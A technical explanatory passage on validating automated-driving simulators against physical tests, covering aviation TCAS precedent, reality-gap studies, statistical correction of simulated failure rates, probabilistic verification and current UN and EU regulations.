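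Simulation and monitoring can find different faults. Monitoring showed that when TCAS told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", some sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it. A simulation in which every pilot understood the instruction could not have revealed this. But European modelling in early 2000 first revealed that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an instruction when the situation changed. Espindle and colleagues say this fault is believed to have contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. The upgrade they tested in 2009 was designed to correct it.

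### Why road traffic is harder to simulate

Aviation researchers had several advantages that developers of automated cars lack. National radar networks already recorded most of the relevant traffic, whoever operated the aircraft. A car company mainly records what its own vehicles detect, and its sensors may miss the vehicle or pedestrian that made another driver swerve.

The aviation task is also narrower than the driving task. Lincoln Laboratory's model covers two aircraft for about a minute and leaves out their exact location. TCAS can only give pilots vertical instructions. A cut-in depends on the shape of the road, the vehicles ahead and behind, the weather and how the two drivers react to each other. A car can brake or steer, and either action may endanger someone else.

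Finally, manufacturers of collision avoidance systems work from a common published standard that includes the decision logic, so other organisations can test that logic. Self-driving car companies use different software, most of it private, and change it often.

Even in aviation, the evidence has limits. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to model encounters with new types of aircraft, so researchers have to rely on experts. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as intended. Good results in simulation therefore cannot show that a system will prevent collisions outside the conditions it was designed for.

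### Validating the simulator

A driving simulator contains models of the sensors, the car, other road users and how often each situation occurs, and engineers can test each model separately. They can compare simulated braking with track measurements at known levels of friction, and simulated sensor readings with real readings of objects at known distances. They can compare simulated drivers with traffic recordings that were not used to build the driver model, and the simulated frequency of each situation with counts from the roads where the car will operate.

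The complete simulator also needs testing, because accurate parts can still interact incorrectly. For example, rain reduces both camera visibility and tyre grip. Separate models of visibility and grip may each be right on average but fail to make poor visibility and poor grip occur together.

A good result for the complete simulator is not enough either, because errors in its parts can cancel out. Suppose a real car takes 0.5 seconds to detect a vehicle and its brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, but the simulator swaps these two delays. The total is still correct, so the simulated car stops in the right place. If engineers then fit brakes that respond in 0.1 seconds and update the simulator to match, the simulated delay will be 0.4 seconds but the real delay will be 0.6. At 30 metres per second, the real car will travel 6 metres further than the simulation predicts.

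The two-aircraft model could not show whether the TCAS upgrade might create conflicts with a third aircraft, so Espindle and colleagues studied this around Boston. They started with 518 recorded encounters, but their simulator reproduced only about a quarter of the observed sequences of TCAS instructions. The radar recorded positions only every few seconds, so errors in the reconstructed flight paths may explain some of the failures. The upgrade caused no additional TCAS instructions involving third aircraft in the encounters they could reproduce, but the remaining encounters might have given different results.

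Engineers can also use physical tests to look for problems that nobody thought to include in the simulator. NASA tested an automated flight-path system this way, using two real helicopters in simulated urban air traffic. The goals included validating the simulation used during development and discovering "unknown unknowns".

Nobody can subject a working nuclear power plant to a severe earthquake to check a simulation. For cases like this, where a full-scale test is impossible, Kwag, Gupta and Dinh (2018), in *Probabilistic risk assessment based model validation method using Bayesian network*, propose an index of how well validated each part of a simulation is. They use a Bayesian network to calculate from these values how well validated the whole system is, and update the values when new experiments or better simulations become available. The method also identifies where further validation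 would be most useful.

A driving example with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose engineers give the sensor model a 99% chance of being accurate enough, the braking model 95% and the model of other drivers 60%. If the simulator needs all three to be accurate and their errors are independent, it has a 56% chance of being good enough. That chance would rise only to 59% if engineers became certain the braking model was accurate enough, but to 85% if they instead raised the driver model's chance to 90%. Recording more drivers would therefore be a better use of money than testing the brakes again.

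The calculation depends on how the engineers arrived at the 60% and on whether the errors are independent. Without full-scale data, the engineers cannot test the combined result directly. The Bayesian network that combines the evidence therefore needs the same scrutiny of its structure and probabilities as any other.

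## How far simulated results carry over, and how to combine them with real tests

Engineers can send a pedestrian dummy across a test track and run the same scene in a simulator, but they can't stage a severe earthquake at a power plant. When they can run both tests, the car may pass both, fail both, pass only in the simulator or fail only in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, warn of false confidence when a car passes only in the simulator and of false alarms when it fails only there. False confidence can put people in danger, and false alarms waste engineers' time.

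Few researchers publish all four counts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. But only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight gave a rate of passes, failures or human takeovers. Most compared sensor readings, images or the car's path instead, and a match in these may not matter for safety. More realistic images can leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test near a braking threshold.

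### The same scenario in a simulator and in reality

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran paired simulated and real tests of a full-size car. The car used Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software that detects objects with neural networks. It turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scene on a digital copy of a Californian test site. In 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the researchers counted as unsafe. They then ran seven of the versions 23 times on the real track with a dummy.

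The two versions that were unsafe in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision. The five versions that were safe in simulation stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 24% to 91% for the first group's rate of unsafe runs and from 68% to almost 100% for the second group's rate of safe runs. They should be wider still, because repeated runs of the same version are not independent.

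Individual results varied a great deal. In one version, the simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one of its three runs. Possible causes included errors in the starting position, simplified vehicle dynamics, different sensor data and different computer hardware. The researchers also had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand. When they fed the timings from the track back into the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the real road sloped slightly uphill. Five repeats of the same simulation gave different paths, so one simulated run per scenario is not enough.

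In four of the six unsafe track runs, the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the remaining run, it detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. A Bayesian network that estimates intentions could make the same kind of mistake.

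Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran many more pairs of simulated and real tests, using a 1:16-scale car that followed a lane on an 11-metre track. They tested three neural networks while degrading the camera images with blur, artificial fog and other effects. In 165 of 285 pairs, the car either passed both tests or failed equally badly in both. The real car did worse in 76 pairs and the simulated car in 44. In another 36 pairs, they added patterns designed to make the car steer wrongly. The results matched in 20 of these, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16.

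The researchers trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, on separate recordings, so some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulator. Using a Bayesian network with the same probability tables in both settings would avoid this problem. Even on undegraded images, the cars' positions in the lane differed between the two settings although the steering commands had similar distributions, so comparing only the models' outputs would have missed the difference.

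Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which tests to repeat physically. In 86 pairs, the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the road, but the real car failed in 25 of them. Of these 25 failures, 21 were in the half of the pairs where the network's predictions had been most uncertain in simulation. Testers of a Bayesian network could similarly start with cases where the posterior is close to a decision threshold. They would still need to test some cases far from the threshold physically, because a network with a missing arrow can give a high probability to the wrong answer.

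### Where the disagreement begins

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a similar small car to find out which part of a simulation causes the disagreement. They tested an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands, and a modular system with separate software for detecting obstacles, planning and control. They added two settings between full simulation and full reality. In one, a real car received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, a program inserted virtual objects into data from the car's own sensors.

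The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road.

| System and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
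| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The car failed in 5 of 29 simulated runs (17%) and 7 of 29 real ones (24%), but no situation caused failures both in simulation and in reality. Someone who saw only the totals might miss this and conclude that the simulator was just slightly optimistic.

Most of the disagreement came from perception. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs on the hard track in both simulation and reality. The simulated car also moved inaccurately, with left turns 45% too tight. Using a real car with simulated sensor data removed this error, but the test results were still unreliable. Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every row. The experiment used one small car indoors and no more than eight runs per row, so it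 does not show that mixed reality would work as well for a full-size car in traffic.

The next table compares the three experiments. In the last experiment, the runs match by system and track, not one to one.

| Experiment | Physical runs | Unsafe in simulation and in reality | Safe in simulation and in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size car, 2020 | 23 | 5 of 8 | 14 of 15 |
| Small car with altered images, 2021 | 321 | Not reported separately | 61 of 86 |
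| Small car in four settings, 2025 | 29 | 0 of 5 | 17 of 24 |

None of these systems was a Bayesian network, so the percentages don't apply to one. But many of the causes lay outside the decision-making software, and a Bayesian network in the same car would receive the same faulty inputs. For example, if a simulator reports every drift to the cut-in network, the car misses 8% of cut-ins, as calculated earlier. If the real camera overlooks a quarter of drifts, the car misses 16% with the same network.

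*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to practitioners from several companies, a simulation good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. A Bayesian network makes this problem easier to investigate, because engineers can record the evidence at each node in both simulated and real tests. If the value of "drift" differs between the two but the network responds correctly to each value, the fault is in the sensors or their simulation. If the evidence is the same but the car's path differs, engineers should check the brakes, steering and timing.

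### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

An inaccurate simulator can still make real tests more informative if engineers measure its error. They run a few scenarios in both settings, then use the average difference to correct the result of a much larger simulation:

corrected failure rate = failure rate in the large simulation + (real failure rate in the pairs − simulated failure rate in the pairs)

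This is a case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a small set of observations with many machine-learning predictions. *PERRY* (2025) gives the same formula for estimating an average. The observations correct the predictions' average error, so the predictions don't have to be accurate, though more accurate ones give a narrower confidence interval.

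Suppose a car fails in 5% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired tests, the real car fails six times. The simulator predicts four of those failures and raises no false alarms. The corrected failure rate is

5% + (6% − 4%) = 7%

The uncertainty comes mainly from the two failures that the simulator missed. The standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The 100 real tests alone would give an estimate of 6% with a standard error of 2.4 points, and it would take about 280 real tests to reduce that to 1.4 points.

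The usual approximate 95% interval around the corrected estimate runs from 4.2% to 9.8%, but it is unreliable because it depends on only two disagreements. If the simulator never raises false alarms, an exact calculation for two misses in 100 gives a range of about 5.2% to 12%. A safety team should use the exact range, because the approximation understates how high the failure rate could be.

The method of control variates adds a weight, β, to the correction. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to combine n pairs with k additional simulated runs:

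estimate = real average in the pairs + β × (average in the additional simulated runs − simulated average in the pairs)

With β = 1, this is the same as the earlier formula. With β = 0, it ignores the simulator. The best value depends on how strongly the real and simulated results vary together, and it multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. In the example, ρ is about 0.81 and the best weight is about 0.97, so the estimate and standard error barely change. *PPI++* (2023) similarly adds an adjustable weight to prediction-powered inference.

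Luo and colleagues tested their method on real driving, using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections and 75 on curved roads. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average deviation from the lane centre. The correction reduced the variance of these estimates by 70–83%. In the best case, matching the precision of the 138 pairs without the simulator would have taken 807 real drives.

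This simulator reconstructed scenes from recordings of real drives, and the same driving policy controlled the car in both settings. These are favourable conditions, and the correlations were above 0.9. If a new software version made the car drive differently, the car would leave the recorded path and the simulator would have to generate more of the scene. Engineers would need new pairs of real and simulated drives to check whether the correlation was still as high.

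Savings can be much smaller. In tests of robot manipulation, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports saving just over 20–25% of the physical testing effort. Luo and colleagues also tried their method on a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

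### When the correction does not help

The simulator has to fail in the same tests as the real car. Suppose it again predicts four failures in the 100 pairs, but all four are false alarms and it misses all six real failures. With β = 1, the corrected estimate is still 7%, but its standard error rises to 3.2 points, worse than with the real tests alone. A well-chosen β would be close to zero and prevent most of this harm, but the simulation would then contribute almost nothing. Results like the small car's on the hard track and in the unfamiliar room would cause this problem, because its real and simulated failures never coincided.

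The paired tests also have to be representative of the larger simulation. The track tests of Fremont and colleagues were not meant to be, because the researchers deliberately chose many dangerous cases. In the 23 runs, the real failure rate was 26% and the simulated rate was 35%. Putting these figures into the formula, along with the 2% failure rate in the large simulation, gives

2% + (26% − 35%) = −7%

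which is impossible. A better calculation weights the unsafe and safe versions by their shares of the simulation:

0.02 × 5/8 + 0.98 × 1/15 = 7.8%

Most of this estimate comes from cases that were safe in simulation, because there are so many of them. But the estimate is probably too high, since 10 of the 15 track runs of these cases came from the edge of the unsafe region. For a trustworthy estimate, the researchers would have needed to choose cases at random within each group, or to weight them as in importance sampling.

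Engineers must also keep the pairs separate from the data they use to adjust the simulator, for the same reason they test a network on new cases. Luo and colleagues similarly train their prediction model on some pairs and calculate the correction from others.

Very rare failures are the hardest case. If the real car fails once in 100,000 runs, a sample of 100 pairs will almost certainly contain no real failures. If the simulator also predicts none in those pairs, the correction is zero, and the formula returns the simulated failure rate with a small standard error. That small error is misleading, because 100 pairs without a missed failure only show that the rate of missed failures is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pairs. Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce that number, but only with prior beliefs the team can defend.

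Engineers can instead apply the correction to a more common event, such as braking late or coming within two metres of another vehicle. This gives useful information about the simulator, but they also need evidence of how often such events lead to crashes. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and would need extending to cover the worst outcomes.

### Does a verified model still describe the system?

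A mathematical proof about a probabilistic model applies to the real system only while the model describes that system accurately. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate the probability that the model is still accurate when the system moves to a new environment. The method covers vehicles that use cameras to estimate their state, such as their position.

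1. The engineers divide the possible states into small cells. For each cell, they record how often the vision software makes each possible estimate and calculate a confidence interval for each probability. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model of how the system moves between states in which the probabilities are ranges.
2. A program called a model checker searches those ranges for the least favourable probabilities. This gives a lower limit on the chance that the vehicle meets a requirement, such as reaching its destination without a collision.
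3. The engineers collect data in the new environment. In each cell, they combine the new counts with a Dirichlet prior, the method described earlier for filling probability tables. They then draw many sets of probabilities from the updated distribution and count how many fall entirely within the original ranges.

In the first case study, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model checker guaranteed at least a 69% chance of success when the vehicle started from the furthest corner. Peper and colleagues then collected four new data sets in the same environment and ten in environments where the estimates had a systematic error. The typical probability that a cell still matched the model was 65–78% in the original environment and zero in all ten altered ones.

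The altered environments were easy to detect because even the mildest reduced the vehicle's success rate from 100% to about 50%. The researchers left out smaller changes that they could not clearly classify, so the experiment does not show whether the method would detect a change that made the vehicle slightly less safe. The other case study, in which a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, was also simulated.

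The reported probabilities are medians over the cells, so half of the cells may be less likely to match the model. The guarantee holds in the new environment only if all the relevant cells match. The probability that they all match is no higher than the probability for the worst cell, and it may be much lower. A median of 75% therefore does not mean that the guarantee has a 75% chance of holding.

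The same calculation can test a claim about the cut-in network. As calculated earlier, slowing for drift alone is right only while fewer than about 6.9% of vehicles that stay in their lane drift. Suppose engineers take the car to a new city and record 500 vehicles that stay in their lane, 30 of which drift. If the calculation starts with one imaginary vehicle that drifts and one that doesn't, the probability that the true rate is below 6.9% is about 75%. If 40 had drifted, it would be about 14%. If 300 of 5,000 had drifted, it would be over 99%.

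If a proof depends on several table entries, an engineer should calculate the probability that all of them are within their limits at once. This calculation still assumes that the network's structure is right in the new city.

### What the rules require

None of the regulations described here sets a separate test for a Bayesian network, but they govern how manufacturers may use evidence from simulation and physical tests for the system that contains it. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

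| Rules | Status | Physical tests | Virtual tests | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | On a track and in public traffic | Allowed if the manufacturer validates the tools against physical tests | Manufacturers monitor incidents and report critical ones |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | In force since September 2022 | On a track and on roads | Allowed after an assessment of their credibility | Manufacturers report safety-related events |
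| UN rules for automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in effect | On a track and in real traffic | Must meet credibility criteria | Manufacturers monitor and report |

The 2026 rules come in two forms because countries approve vehicles differently. A UN regulation is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Countries have six months to object to a new regulation before it can take effect. A global technical regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it has no legal force until the country adopts it into national law.

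UN Regulation 157 includes a specific requirement for cut-ins. In its original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle is slower, keeps a steady speed and has visibly moved sideways for at least 0.72 seconds before it is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. At that moment, the time to collision has to be longer than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

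At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before the car starts braking at 6 m/s². If a network needed one second of sideways movement to recognise a cut-in, it would use up 0.28 of those 0.35 seconds and leave only 0.07 seconds for the brakes to respond, so even a well-calibrated network could cause the car to fail.

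The EU regulation covers a wider range of evidence. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management and safety concept, and tests the vehicle in scenarios relevant to its operating domain. The regulation gives an indicative safety target of one fatality in ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this with road tests alone would take about 30 million hours without a fatality, so much of the argument for safety has to come from the other evidence.

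The UN's New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving, a set of guidelines that preceded the 2026 rules, lists five properties for assessing the credibility of a virtual test: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users are properly trained, and whether it suits its intended purpose. Under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, the manufacturer also has to document where its data came from and how uncertain the results are.

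ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot recognise a vehicle in heavy rain. A wrong probability in a correctly coded Bayesian network is the same kind of hazard. Manufacturers who follow the standard must look for both known and unknown hazardous situations, but following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

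The regulations set no universal limit on how often simulated and physical tests may disagree, so a manufacturer has to define a suitable limit for each use and justify it to the authority. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for research to turn such general requirements into measurable criteria, and for benchmarks that report all four combinations of pass and fail in simulated and physical tests. Corrected estimates and the method of Peper and colleagues could help provide this evidence, but they are research proposals that none of the regulations in the table requires.
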